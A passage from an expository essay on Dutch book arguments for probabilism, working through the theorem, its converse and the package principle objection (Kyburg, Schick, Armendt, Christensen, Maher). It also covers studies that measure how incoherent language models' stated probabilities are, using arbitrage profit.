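# Dutch Book Arguments, the Package Principle and the Credences of Learned Agents

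## Credences, bets and the Dutch book theorem

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses the bettor money whatever happens, although the bettor accepts the price of each bet as fair. Philosophers and statisticians argue that if a person's degrees of belief lead to prices that guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the degrees of belief themselves. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, mentioned the idea almost in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at it independently and made it the foundation of a theory of personal probability in *La prévision* (1937). The origin of the name is unclear. Some people trace it to the reputation of seventeenth-century Dutch merchants for canny dealing, but Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, considers this speculative.

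The bettors in this literature were at first idealised people. Researchers now apply the same mathematics to language models. They ask a model for many probabilities and compute how much a bettor could be sure of winning at the corresponding odds.

### Credences and prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who regards a coin as fair has credence 0.5 that it will land heads. Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey the axioms of probability. Take a finite set of propositions that contains the negation of each member and the disjunction ("A or B") of any two, and write c(A) for an agent's credence in A. The axioms are then:

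- Non-negativity: c(A) is at least 0 for every A.
- Normalisation: c(T) = 1 for every tautology T, that is, for every proposition that logic alone makes true.
- Finite additivity: c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) whenever A and B are incompatible, meaning that they cannot both be true.

These imply that no credence exceeds 1. The credences in A and in not-A sum to 1 because "A or not-A" is a tautology, and neither credence is negative.

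Real agents rarely have a credence in every proposition in such a set. Credences in only some of the propositions are coherent if they can be extended to a probability function on the whole set. An agent with credence 0.7 in each of two incompatible propositions is incoherent even if it has never considered their disjunction, because additivity would require a credence of 1.4 in that disjunction.

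A bet on A with a stake of $100 pays its holder $100 if A is true and nothing if A is false. An agent that buys this bet for $30 gains $70 if A is true and loses $30 if A is false. An agent that sells it for $30 keeps the $30 but owes $100 if A is true. Selling a bet on A for $30 has the same effect on the agent's wealth as buying a bet on not-A for $70, so an agent that buys and sells bets can bet for or against any proposition.

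The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by the agent's credences. For an agent with credence 0.3 in A, the $100 bet on A has an expected payoff of 0.3 × $100 + 0.7 × $0 = $30. At a price of $30, buying and selling the bet both have an expected gain of zero, so the agent is indifferent between them. This $30 is the agent's betting price. Dividing it by the $100 stake gives the agent's credence, and de Finetti went further and identified credences with such ratios.

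Money stands in here for utility, which measures how much an agent wants an outcome. Decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which may not be the one with the highest expected payout. For example, the dollar that completes a bus fare can be worth far more to a stranded traveller than the next dollar. The arithmetic below assumes an agent that cares only about money and values every dollar equally, so expected payout and expected utility rank its options the same way.

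### A loss in every state

Suppose A and B are incompatible propositions, such as "the incumbent wins the election" and "the challenger wins the election" in a race with other candidates. An agent has credence 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.5 in "A or B". Additivity requires a credence of 0.6 in "A or B", so the agent's credences are incoherent.

Each bet has a stake of $100. The agent's prices are $30 for the bet on A, $30 for the bet on B and $50 for the bet on "A or B". A bettor sells the agent the first two bets for $60 in total and buys the third from it for $50. Since A and B cannot both be true, three states are possible.

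| State | Bet on A, bought for $30 | Bet on B, bought for $30 | Bet on "A or B", sold for $50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | +$70 | −$30 | −$50 | −$10 |
| B is true | −$30 | +$70 | −$50 | −$10 |
| Neither is true | −$30 | −$30 | +$50 | −$10 |

The agent loses $10 in each. Yet every bet in the table is fair by the agent's own lights. The expected gain on the first is 0.3 × $70 − 0.7 × $30 = $0, the second has the same terms, and the third comes to 0.5 × $50 − 0.5 × $50 = $0. (These sums give the negation of a proposition whatever credence the proposition leaves over. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes, Hedden has pointed out that a significant part of probabilism thereby enters along with the pricing rule.)

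A bet on A and a bet on B together amount to a bet on "A or B", since the pair pays $100 if either is true and nothing otherwise. The agent loses money because it pays $60 for the pair and sells the equivalent bet for $50.

The example generalizes to other numbers. Let the stake be S and the agent's credences be a in A, b in B and d in "A or B", where A and B are incompatible. If a + b is greater than d, the agent buys the bets on A and on B for (a + b)S and sells the bet on "A or B" for dS, for an initial loss of (a + b − d)S. If either A or B turns out to be true, the agent collects S on one bet and pays out S on another. If neither is true, no money moves. The later payments cancel in every case, so the agent never recovers the initial loss. If a + b is less than d, the bettor reverses each trade, so the agent sells the two separate bets, buys the bet on "A or B" and loses (d − a − b)S.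 This method guarantees a loss unless a + b = d.

In *Coherence*, Skyrms describes a bookmaker who makes the opposite mistake. The bookmaker trades contracts that pay a pound of gold if the bet wins. He values a contract on Stewball winning a race at one ounce, a contract on Molly winning at one ounce, and a contract on either of them winning at four ounces. A customer buys the two single-horse contracts for two ounces, sells the bookmaker the either-horse contract for four, and is two ounces ahead before the race starts. The customer can repeat the trade with the winnings.

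The other two axioms need only one bet each. If an agent's betting price for a proposition is negative, it will pay someone to accept a bet that can never return the agent any money. If its credence in a tautology is t, with t below 1, it will sell for tS a bet on which it must pay out S, losing (1 − t)S. If t is above 1, it will buy the same bet for more than the bet can return. Together these cases give the Dutch book theorem: if an agent's betting prices violate the axioms of probability, there is a finite set of bets at those prices that guarantees the agent a net loss.

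"Guarantees" means a loss in every state on a list of possible states, assuming that both sides place and settle the bets. The list must be chosen carefully. If it contains only states that agree with what everybody knows, an agent with credence 0.9 in a known fact faces a sure loss without breaking any axiom. If it contains every state the agent cannot rule out, an agent unsure of a hard theorem in logic does not count as facing a sure loss. Tests on language models can be designed to avoid this problem. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about a stock's return the next day, divided the possible returns into four non-overlapping ranges, and built all their events from these ranges, so they knew exactly which combinations could occur.

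### Why coherent prices are safe

The Dutch book theorem alone gives no reason to obey the axioms, because agents who obey them might also be open to a sure loss. The converse Dutch book theorem rules this out. If an agent's betting prices obey the axioms of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955. Ramsey seems to have known the result, though no proof by him survives.

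The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a short proof using expected values. If the credences are coherent, a single set of non-negative weights on the possible states, summing to 1, yields all of them. Under those weights, each bet has an expected gain of zero at the agent's own price. In each state, the gain on a set of bets is the sum of the gains on its members, so the expected gain on the set is the sum of their expected gains, which is also zero. If the agent lost in every state, the expected gain would be negative, so at least one state must leave the agent without a loss.

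The proof fails for the agent with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 because no set of weights fits all three. The first two credences put a weight of 0.3 on the state where A is true and 0.3 on the state where B is true. That gives "A or B" a weight of 0.6, but the agent's credence in it is 0.5. If the third credence were raised to 0.6, the three bets in the table would add up to zero in every state. Lowering the credences in A and B to 0.25 each would also work, since coherence does not determine which credence was wrong.

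De Finetti also gave a geometrical proof that covers both the theorem and its converse. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* presents it for any finite set of propositions. The proof represents each state as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per proposition. In the running example the lists are (1, 0, 1) if A is true, (0, 1, 1) if B is true and (0, 0, 0) if neither is. Coherent credences are the weighted averages of these lists, which form a triangle in space with the three lists at its corners. The agent's credences, (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), lie outside that triangle. Any point outside the triangle lies further along some direction than every corner does, and that direction, read as a list of stakes, is a Dutch book. In this example the direction is (1, 1, −1), which means buying the bets on A and on B and selling the bet on "A or B". It is at right angles to the triangle, so the loss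 is the same $10 in all three states. No such direction exists for a point in the triangle, because in every direction some corner lies at least as far along as the point does.

The picture also suggests a way to measure how incoherent an agent is. The arbitrage profit of a set of stated probabilities is the largest gain, per unit of total stake, that a bettor could guarantee against them. In the running example, the bettor is guaranteed $10 on a total stake of $300, so the arbitrage profit is 1/30, or about 0.033. Andrews and Sarkar use this measure for language models, and they review the proof that it equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest change made to any single probability. In the example, the nearest coherent credences are about 0.267, 0.267 and 0.533.

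Coherence is a weak requirement, however, and does not ensure accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent tomorrow is coherent but presumably wrong about all of them.

### From the theorem to a claim about rationality

Everything so far is mathematics about prices, and hardly anyone disputes it. Probabilism is a claim about what rational agents believe. To get from one to the other, the Dutch book argument needs further premises:

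1. Credence fixes price. An agent with credence p in a proposition values a bet on it with stake S at pS, and is willing to buy or sell the bet at that price.
2. Prices add up across bets. An agent values a set of bets at the sum of the values it gives to each bet alone. Philosophers call this the package principle.
3. A sure loss is a defect. An agent whose prices expose it to a loss in every possible state, when other prices would not have done so, is in some way irrational.
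4. The defect lies in the credences, and not merely in the agent's desires or its way of betting.

Together with the theorem and its converse, these premises lead to the conclusion that an agent whose credences violate the axioms is irrational as a believer. Critics dispute the first premise because a price also depends on what the agent wants, and the second because the worth of a bet can depend on the agent's other bets.

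The second premise, the package principle, is easy to overlook. Hájek's outline of the argument doesn't list it separately. As he points out, it enters at the step from "there is a Dutch book at your prices" to "you are susceptible to a sure loss". *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* lists it separately, next to the premise that credence fixes price. In the running example, the three bets together have a net payout of zero in every state. An agent that obeys the package principle nevertheless values them at $30 + $30 − $50 = $10, and pays $10 for them. An agent that looked at the three bets as a whole could see that they were worthless. The argument for additivity depends entirely on the package principle, but the arguments for non-negativity and normalisation don't need it, because a single bet is enough to cause a sure loss for an agent that violates either one.

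Skyrms argues for the package principle using an agent that values only gold and values every ounce equally. He defines the aggregate of two bets as the arrangement that pays the sum of their payoffs in each state. Someone who sells one bet for an ounce of gold and another for two ounces has in effect sold the aggregate for three ounces, so consistent prices should add. If A and B are incompatible, it follows logically that a bet on A and a bet on B aggregate to a bet on "A or B".

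The third premise is less secure than it looks if the betting is taken literally, because an incoherent agent can turn down the bets or never meet anyone clever enough to offer them. The agent could even profit. If a bettor took the opposite side of each trade in the table, the agent would gain $10 in every state, and Hájek uses this symmetry to construct a "Czech book argument" for violating the axioms. His remedy is to suppose that agents accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. This breaks the symmetry, because coherent agents can then make sure gains too, while only incoherent agents are open to sure losses. For example, an agent with credences of 0.3 in A and 0.7 in not-A will buy a $100 bet on A for $20 and a $100 bet on not-A for $60, and so gain $20 whatever happens.

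A sure loss can be the better option, as when the alternative to losing a penny is a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Violating the probability axioms can also be reasonable. Someone who cannot tell whether a complicated formula is a logical truth may do well to be unsure of it, so Hájek takes the argument to concern ideal agents who know all of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, incoherence is most closely tied to actual loss when the agent has to post prices, cannot refuse a bet and faces an opponent who plays to win. Those conditions are rare, and even then the advice is only to post coherent prices, which could be prudent whatever the agent believed.

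The remaining premise is that the fault lies in the credences. Hájek borrows an example from David Christensen in which a Bayesian thought police tortures everyone who breaks the probability axioms. Breaking them would be foolish, but the torture would not show that anything was wrong with the beliefs. A defender of probabilism has to explain why a guaranteed betting loss is better evidence of faulty beliefs than the torture would be.

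### Agents that come out of training

A learned agent is a system whose choices and reports come from training, not from a written decision rule. A conventional betting program might store one table of probabilities and calculate every price from it, so its prices would be coherent if the table were. Nobody writes such a table for a language model, which generates its answer a few characters at a time from the text in front of it. When a user asks for a probability, the model generates the number in the same way. Whether that number expresses a credence is a separate question. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense.

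A session is one run of a model with its own text history, which other runs cannot see. Andrews and Sarkar elicited most of their probabilities by asking about one event per session, to imitate users whose questions share no context. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave 0.4000 for a return in one range, 0.3833 for a return in the adjacent range and 0.8167 for a return in either. The two separate figures sum to 0.7833. A bettor who bought the separate bets and sold the joint one, with each bet paying a third of a dollar if it won, would be about 1.1 cents ahead in every state. The answers were not offers to trade, so nobody could collect this money, and Andrews and Sarkar use the profit only as a measure of incoherence.

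If the model trades at the prices it gives, the first run buys the bet on A for $30, the second buys the bet on B for $30, and the third sells the bet on "A or B" for $50. No single run has made a bet that is sure to lose. The first gains $70 if A is true, and the third gains $50 if neither A nor B is. The $10 loss appears only in the three accounts combined. If all three offers had come up in one session, the model would have produced its third answer from text that included the first two purchases, and it might have priced the joint bet at $60 or declined to sell.

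Many arrangements fall between these two. A user may make some offers in one conversation and others in the next, or a memory file may carry only some past trades into a new session. Betting is then partly aggregated, because the agent judges some offers in light of the bets it already holds and others in isolation. Training may do little to make up for the missing trades. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, observes that the standard objective for training a model to predict text never compares the model's answers to one proposition across two contexts, so it does not directly push those answers to agree. The paper is a preprint by an author without an institutional affiliation, but this observation follows from the form of the objective and does not depend on the paper's experiments.

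Partial aggregation does not always prevent a Dutch book. If the model buys the bets on A and on B in one session, it can work out in that session that it has paid $60 for the equivalent of a bet on "A or B". In another session, with no record of those purchases, it may still sell the same bet for $50.

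## The package principle objection

The agent in the running example considers each of the three bets fair. It does not follow that the agent considers the three fair together, and the Dutch book argument requires the agent to make all three. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher critical of Bayesian theories of belief, objected to the inference from the first judgment to the second in "Subjective Probability: Criticisms, Reflections, and Problems" (1978). Frederic Schick developed the objection in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986) and made a parallel complaint about money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent with what it had and less money.

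The objection is that bets are like other goods, and the value of a combination of goods need not be the sum of the values of its parts. A left shoe is worth little without the right one, and a second umbrella is worth less than the first. An agent that names a price for a bet on its own is not committed to paying that price on top of other bets, so it can find each bet fair and still refuse the set.

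Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, defends the Dutch book argument but states the objection with care. Writing V for the value that the agent puts on a bet, he points out that the case for additivity needs two equalities:

V(bet on A) + V(bet on B) = V(both bets) = V(bet on "A or B")

The equality on the right is hard to deny. The pair has the same payoffs as the bet on "A or B", so an agent that priced them differently would be giving two prices to the same thing. The equality on the left is the package principle, and consistency alone doesn't require it. An agent can value the pair at $50, the bet on "A or B" at $50 and each bet on its own at $30 without giving two values to the same thing.

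### Refusing the second bet

Suppose the agent in the running example has bought the bet on A for $30, and the bettor now offers it the bet on B for another $30. If the agent accepts, it will hold the equivalent of a bet on "A or B", which it values at $50. It already holds a bet it values at $30, so the bet on B adds only $20, and the agent refuses to pay $30. It would have paid $30 for the bet on B if it held no other bet, even though its credence in B is 0.3 in both cases.

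The bettor gains nothing by changing the order of the offers. In the table below, the agent values its holdings at the price of a single bet with the same payoffs.

| Agent's position | Bettor's offer | What the agent would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the bet on A | Sell it the bet on B for $30 | Pay at most $20 | Refusal |
| Holds the bet on A | Buy the bet on "A or B" from it for $50 | Receive at least $60 | Refusal |
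| Has sold the bet on "A or B" | Sell it the bet on A for $30 | Pay at most $20 | Refusal |

An agent that holds the bet on A and sells the bet on "A or B" ends up owing $100 if B is true and nothing otherwise. It values that debt at −$30 and gives up a position worth $30, so it wants the $60 shown in the middle row as compensation. The remaining cases are the same with A and B exchanged. Whichever bet comes first, the agent refuses both of the others at the bettor's prices.

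If an agent never pays more for a trade than the trade adds to the value of its holdings, its total payments cannot exceed the net increase in that value. The complete book pays nothing in any state, so its value is zero, and the agent will not pay $10 to acquire it in any number of steps.

This agent does need a way to value holdings that match no single bet, and its three credences don't determine one. Two bets on A and one on B pay $200 if A is true, $100 if B is true and nothing otherwise. Adding the separate prices gives $90. But one bet on A and one on "A or B" have the same payoffs and a total price of $80, and buying two bets on "A or B" while selling one on B gives the same payoffs for $70. An agent whose valuation depended on how the holding was described could buy it at $90 and sell it at $70.

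One rule avoids the trouble by starting from the worst payoff and pricing the rest in layers. Here the worst payoff is zero. The holdings pay a first $100 if A or B is true, which is worth $50, and a further $100 if A is true, which is worth $30, so the agent values them at $80. As long as its credences lie between 0 and 1, the agent never values a layer above the amount that layer can pay, so it never values its holdings above the most they could pay. It therefore never buys holdings that are sure to lose money, even though its credences are still 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5.

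### Why the values fail to add

Values can fail to add for quite different reasons, and only some of them have anything to do with incoherence.

Placing one bet can change the value of another. Hájek gives the example of a man who is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so placing a bet on Labour would make him less confident about her mood and lower the value to him of a bet on it. Neither price alone would reveal this connection. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* (2018), describes a more extreme case. An agent has made a high-stakes bet that she will buy no more bets that day, so she may rationally turn down every later offer, however good the odds. A bet can even affect its own value. Someone nearly certain that she will buy no bets today may still be unwilling to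 pay much for a bet on that proposition, since buying the bet would make the proposition false.

The value of an extra dollar can also depend on how much money a person has. Armendt imagines a traveller with $2 who needs $1 for the bus but would prefer a cab for $6. He is willing to risk $1 for a chance to win $6 if a fair die lands six, and equally willing to make the same bet on a five. With either bet alone, he has a one-in-six chance of taking the cab and otherwise takes the bus. With both, he has a one-in-three chance of taking the cab but otherwise has to walk home. He therefore accepts either bet but refuses the pair, even though his credences of 1/6 in each number and 1/3 in one or the other are coherent. The same thing happens less abruptly to anyone for whom each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. Uneven value can also make a package worth more than the sum of its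 parts. In an example from Hájek, two prizes are each too small to buy a bus ticket but together are enough.

Neither explanation fits the running example, where the agent values every dollar equally and no bet affects any other. Its prices of $30 and $30 don't add up to $50 because its credences of 0.3 and 0.3 don't add up to 0.5. The non-additive prices are the incoherent credences expressed in dollars, so a critic who relies on this case has not identified a complication about money or marriage that the Dutch book argument left out.

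### The charge of circularity

This last case makes the package principle look like the conclusion in disguise. Take an agent that values money evenly, so that it values a bet on A with stake S at c(A)S. Putting such values into Armendt's two equalities gives

c(A)S + c(B)S = c(A or B)S,

and dividing by S gives the additivity axiom. There is no bettor in this derivation and no loss. Anyone who grants that prices add for bets on incompatible propositions has already granted, in effect, that credences add. Someone who doubts that credences must add has just as much reason to doubt the package principle, and the spectacle of a sure loss gives no extra reason to accept it, because the sure loss occurs only if the agent obeys the principle.

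The objection isn't quite that the package principle and the conclusion are the same claim, since the derivation also requires that credence fix price and that bets with equal payoffs have equal value. The premises of any valid argument jointly imply its conclusion, and this alone doesn't make the argument circular. The package principle might also have independent support, since it covers bets on unrelated propositions too, and people add up prices for most of what they buy.

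However, that support is weaker than it looks. The earlier argument from bets sold for gold shows only that the proceeds of completed sales add up, and the critic's agent would not complete both sales at those prices. Some defenders simply rely on the assumption. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* uses "a plausible additivity assumption" to infer from a guaranteed gain or loss that the prices cannot all be fair. The assumption is plausible for most agents that value each unit of money equally, but the dispute is about an agent for which it fails only because the agent's credences are not additive.

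### Small stakes and payoffs in utility

De Finetti and others proposed keeping the stakes low, which deals well with the uneven value of money. If the traveller had $2,000 instead of $2, losing two bets would be about twice as bad as losing one, and his prices for small bets would very nearly add. But the stakes can also be too low, because people may not bother with tiny bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ramsey's remark about "reluctance to bother with trifles" and suggests that there may be a middle range where money is a reasonable measure of a bet's value.

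Small stakes don't help the husband in Hájek's example if his wife objects to the betting itself rather than the amount. They don't help with the running example either. With stakes of $1, the agent prices the bets at 30, 30 and 50 cents, and once it holds the bet on A, it will pay only 20 cents for the bet on B.

A more thorough remedy is to have the bets pay in units of utility, so that each unit is worth the same whatever the agent already has. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that bettors can't hand over utility as they would goods, and that the proposal assumes, directly or indirectly, that utilities add across bets.

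Armendt makes a better argument from the size of the stakes. Critics who deny that values add often appeal to a fear that losses compound, so that losing two bets is more than twice as bad as losing one. Armendt replies that losing one bet of twice the size should then also be more than twice as bad. Someone who would risk $1 to win $6 on a five should hesitate to risk $2 to win $12. But the standard theory already assumes that a given credence goes with the same odds at every stake, or at least over a suitable range. A critic who fears compounded losses should therefore have rejected that assumption before considering packages. Such a critic has rejected the Bayesian picture of belief but has not found a fallacy in the Dutch book argument.

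This is a good answer to critics who reason from a dislike of large losses. It doesn't apply to the agent with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which pays $30 for a $100 bet on A and $60 for a $200 bet on A. Its odds are the same at every stake, but its prices for A and B still aren't additive. Armendt also concedes that his reply covers only agents that value the parts at more than the whole. The bookmaker who took bets on Stewball and Molly makes the opposite mistake of valuing the whole at more than the parts, as does a customer who pays more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow policies that together provide the same coverage. Armendt thinks such examples are too hard to find to undermine the use of betting to illustrate belief, but he doesn't claim to have ruled them out.

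### Bets offered together and bets offered one by one

The agent that refuses the second bet is offered the bets one after the other, so a defender can reply that it may have changed its mind between offers. Probabilism is a claim about credences held at a single moment, so Armendt considers the sequential version of the objection out of place.

The gap that Armendt identified remains even if the bettor offers all three bets at once. The agent can still, at the same moment, value the bet on A at $30, the bet on B at $30 and the pair at $50. Simultaneous offers do rule out a change of mind between bets, and they prevent the first purchase from altering the agent's situation before the second offer. But they also make the sure loss easier to avoid, since the agent can see the whole book before it accepts any part.

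The bettor does better against an agent that considers each bet as though it held no others. Such an agent accepts all three and loses $10. A language model that prices each bet in a fresh session could be in this position. The sure loss requires both incoherent prices and isolated decisions. An agent with coherent prices can ignore its holdings just as completely and, by the converse Dutch book theorem, still avoid a sure loss.

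Schwarz tries to turn this into an argument about any incoherent agent. He imagines a counterpart, Y, who has the same credences, cares only about the money she will make from the transaction in front of her, and always maximises expected utility. To keep the bets from interfering with each other, he considers only propositions on which the credences are stable, meaning that buying or selling a bet on one of them does not change the agent's credence in that proposition or in those still to be bet on. If the credences are incoherent over a list of stable propositions, Y accepts every bet in the book, even if the original agent would have refused the set.

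Y is certain to lose money, but it is less clear that this makes her irrational, and Schwarz says he isn't entirely happy with the premise that it does. By construction, Y does not care about her total wealth, so the loss doesn't frustrate any of her desires. Schwarz would prefer a counterpart who cares about the combined outcome of her bets, because a sure loss would plainly be a failure for her. But such a counterpart would have a reason to refuse the second bet. Schwarz notes that Brian Skyrms found a way around this problem in 1993 for conditionalisation, the rule for revising credences when new evidence arrives, but the solution doesn't carry over to additivity.

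### A principle for rational agents

So far the package principle has been a description of how an agent values bets. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states it as a norm instead. If an agent ought to pay one price for the first bet and another for the second, it ought to pay the sum of the two prices for the pair. To refute this version, a critic can't just point to an agent that refuses the pair, but has to show that the refusal can be rational.

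Counterexamples to a fully general package principle are easy to find. The traveller who wants to get home and the husband who knows his wife both have good reasons to reject packages whose members they would accept. Hájek takes a starker example, with an infinite package, from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she must leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much as possible. Each piece is worth taking, but if she takes them all she must leave. The example shows that a rational agent can approve of each choice in a collection and disapprove of the collection, though it does not directly refute the argument for finite additivity, which needs only three bets.

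The defender can adopt a narrower norm that applies only when each extra unit of money has the same value and the bets don't interfere with one another. Hájek objects that this norm no longer covers some of the people the argument was supposed to criticise. Someone might violate the axioms only in their credences about propositions for which bets do interfere. No suitable Dutch book could then be made against that person, although a probabilist holds that every violation is irrational.

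Schwarz's stable propositions give a reasonable answer. He assumes that if the axioms apply to our credences in stable propositions, they apply to all our credences, since they are supposed to be general requirements on belief. He finds a similar move in Richard Jeffrey, who thought that the laws of probability should be the same for ball games as for distant planets, even though bets about the planets may never pay out. Schwarz also observes that incoherence tends to spread. An agent that violates additivity for A and B will violate it for many other propositions, so it would take some fine-tuning to limit the violations to cases with interference. Schwarz doesn't prove that the axioms apply everywhere or nowhere, but a critic who rejected this assumption would have to explain why additivity governs beliefs about football and not beliefs about a spouse's mood.

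Once the defender has set aside interference and the uneven value of money, the only remaining case is an agent whose prices fail to add because of its credences. Expected utilities add if the credences are coherent, but this agent's are not, so the defender can't simply say that rational agents maximise expected utility. The agent can calculate the expected payoff of the pair bet by bet, and get 0.3 × $100 + 0.3 × $100 = $60. It can also treat the pair as a bet on "A or B", and get 0.5 × $100 = $50. The instruction to maximise expected value doesn't determine which figure to use, unless it already includes the demand for coherence.

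Decision theorists have tried to justify that demand from principles about preference. They prove that any agent whose preferences satisfy axioms such as transitivity behaves as if it had a probability function and maximised expected utility. Additive values then follow. Armendt grants that these theorems are powerful, but observes that their designers chose some of the axioms to get this result. Jeffrey admitted this about one of his own: "The axiom is there because we need it." A critic can therefore extend the objection about bets to the axioms of preference. Armendt fairly responds that suspicion about how the axioms were chosen is not enough, and that the critic should name an axiom and explain why a rational agent may violate it.

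Under any of these replies, the agent with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 can still refuse to buy the complete book. Refusing saves it $10 but doesn't change its credences, so Armendt and David Christensen look for the defect in the agent's attitude to the separate bets, whether or not it ever makes them.

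## The reply that a Dutch book diagnoses belief

Some defenders of the Dutch book argument regard the $10 loss, which the agent avoids by refusing, as only a symptom. They think the underlying problem is that the agent assigns two different values to the same prospect, which would be a fault even if nobody ever offered it a bet.

### Two values for one prospect

Ramsey seems to have held this view. In "Truth and Probability" he set out axioms for preferences between gambles and derived the laws of probability from them. He then remarked that anyone who broke those laws would choose differently when the same options were worded differently, which he called absurd. He mentioned the cunning bettor only after that. Armendt, following Skyrms, takes the bettor to illustrate a situation that was already bad.

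Armendt calls the fault divided-mind inconsistency, which means giving the same thing two different choice-guiding values at the same time. Suppose an investor would pay $60 for a share listed under its ticker symbol and would sell the same share for $50 under the company's name. A trader who noticed could sell it to her for $60, buy it back for $50 and start again. For Armendt, a Dutch book works the same way, with bets in place of shares.

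Armendt treats the rule against divided-mind inconsistency as basic, not as a consequence of the advice to pursue one's goals effectively. He thinks it would be hard to find a more secure principle to derive it from. Other concerns can still outweigh the rule. If a rich patron paid people to value things inconsistently, it might be sensible to take the money, but the valuations would still be flawed. The flaw doesn't make someone a fool, since it may be a small slip in a complicated situation. Armendt can therefore set aside the complaints that cunning bettors don't exist and that many bets never pay out, because they concern only what he calls the drama and not the situation it illustrates.

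The diagnosis fits some axioms better than others, and it fits normalisation well. A bet that pays $1 if a tautology is true is equivalent to a gift of $1, so an agent that prices the bet at 90 cents has given one thing two different values. The diagnosis is less obvious for a credence above 1, which leads an agent to pay more for a bet than the bet can return. Armendt compares this to hiring an arsonist, who may or may not succeed, to burn down one's own house. The mistake is to pay for the chance of a loss with no prospect of a gain, and he allows that it may involve more than inconsistency. This doesn't trouble him much, because this axiom mostly just sets the scale for measuring credence.

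Additivity is the hard case for this reply. The agent that refuses the second bet puts the same price on the pair of bets, one on A and one on B, as on the single bet on "A or B", so it doesn't have a divided mind in this sense. Schick exploited this weakness. To answer him, a defender has to find something wrong with the agent's separate prices for the bets on A, on B and on "A or B".

### Fair odds without betting

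Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, in the second edition of *Scientific Reasoning* (1993), ask which odds a person considers fair, not which bets the person would accept. Fair odds give neither side an advantage, and someone can have a view about them without wanting to bet. They reason that if no bet in a set favours either side, the whole set doesn't either. But a set of bets that costs one side money in every state favours the other side, so the odds can't all be fair. A person who considers them all fair is therefore mistaken, whether or not any money changes hands.

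This reply still uses the package principle, but now as the claim that a set of fair bets is itself fair. This is easier to accept than the claim about value. The traveller who needs his bus fare can agree that two bets on a die are fair, both separately and as a pair, and still refuse the pair because he doesn't want to walk home. But someone who doubts additivity can ask why fair bets should make a fair set. The natural answer is that the advantage in a set of bets is the sum of the advantages in its members, so bets with zero advantage make a set with zero advantage. That is true if advantage means expected gain under a single probability function, but whether credences must fit such a function is the question at issue.

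Christensen (1996) developed a similar defence in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, which first rejects the idea that incoherence is at bottom an inconsistency of preference. Someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" has made an intellectual mistake, and it would be odd to locate that mistake in what the person wants unless beliefs consisted, at least partly, of preferences. Some philosophers of mind do think that its typical causes and effects make a belief what it is. But those effects include other beliefs as well as choices. The probability axioms are interesting as norms only because a belief can fail to produce the other beliefs it typically leads to, as when a strong belief in P comes without an equally strong belief in "P or Q". If that can happen, Christensen sees no reason why a strong belief in P couldn't also come without the usual preference for a prize that depends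 on P.

He then imagines agents that have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thought P more likely than "P or Q", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs. The problem couldn't be inconsistent preferences, because the agent has none, and it seems strained to say that the problem is the preferences it would have if it had any.

Christensen therefore proposes a link of justification between credences and bets. A credence of 2/3 in P "sanctions as fair" a bet at 2:1 odds, meaning that it justifies the agent in regarding the bet as fair, other things being equal. One such bet wins $100 if P is true and loses $200 if P is false. An agent that dislikes risk may still have good reason to turn the bet down. If a bettor can work out in advance how to inflict a sure loss at a set of odds, something is wrong with the odds, and if a single set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds as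 fair, something is wrong with the beliefs too. The beliefs must belong to a single set because a bettor can also profit for certain from two people who merely disagree, as Christensen had pointed out in 1991.

Armendt and Christensen both treat the loss as a symptom. Armendt takes it to be a symptom of conflicting evaluations, while Christensen holds that the irrationality lies in the beliefs and that conflicting evaluations are another symptom of it. Christensen's view also covers agents that don't evaluate anything, but it gives up Armendt's simplest argument, that nobody should put two values on the same thing.

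### Maher's criticism and the simple agent

Patrick Maher, a philosopher of science, examined these defences in "Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments" (1997) and found none convincing. He favoured deriving probabilism from axioms about preference instead. He had two main objections to Christensen's version.

One difficulty is that Christensen had not spelled out what "other things being equal" means. A set of odds might be bad for an agent only because other things are not equal. One bet can change what another is worth, as it did for the traveller with $2, and taking both can then leave an agent worse off even if its beliefs are faultless.

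Maher also objects that the argument needs an additional premise, namely that if an agent's beliefs sanction each of two bets as fair, they also sanction the sum of the two bets as fair. In the running example, the credences in A and in B sanction a price of $30 for each bet. With the additional premise, they together sanction a price of $60 for the pair. Without it, only the credence in "A or B" bears on the pair, and that credence sanctions $50. Maher observed that some violations of additivity also violate this premise, so a defender can't use additivity to support it without begging the question.

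Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, responds by restricting the argument to what he calls a simple agent. A simple agent wants more money, values every extra dollar equally and cares about nothing else. This makes the "other things being equal" clause unnecessary. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If an agent's credences violate the probability axioms, there is a set of monetary bets, at odds that match those credences, on which the agent is sure to lose money.
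2. A simple agent's credences sanction as fair monetary bets at odds that match them.
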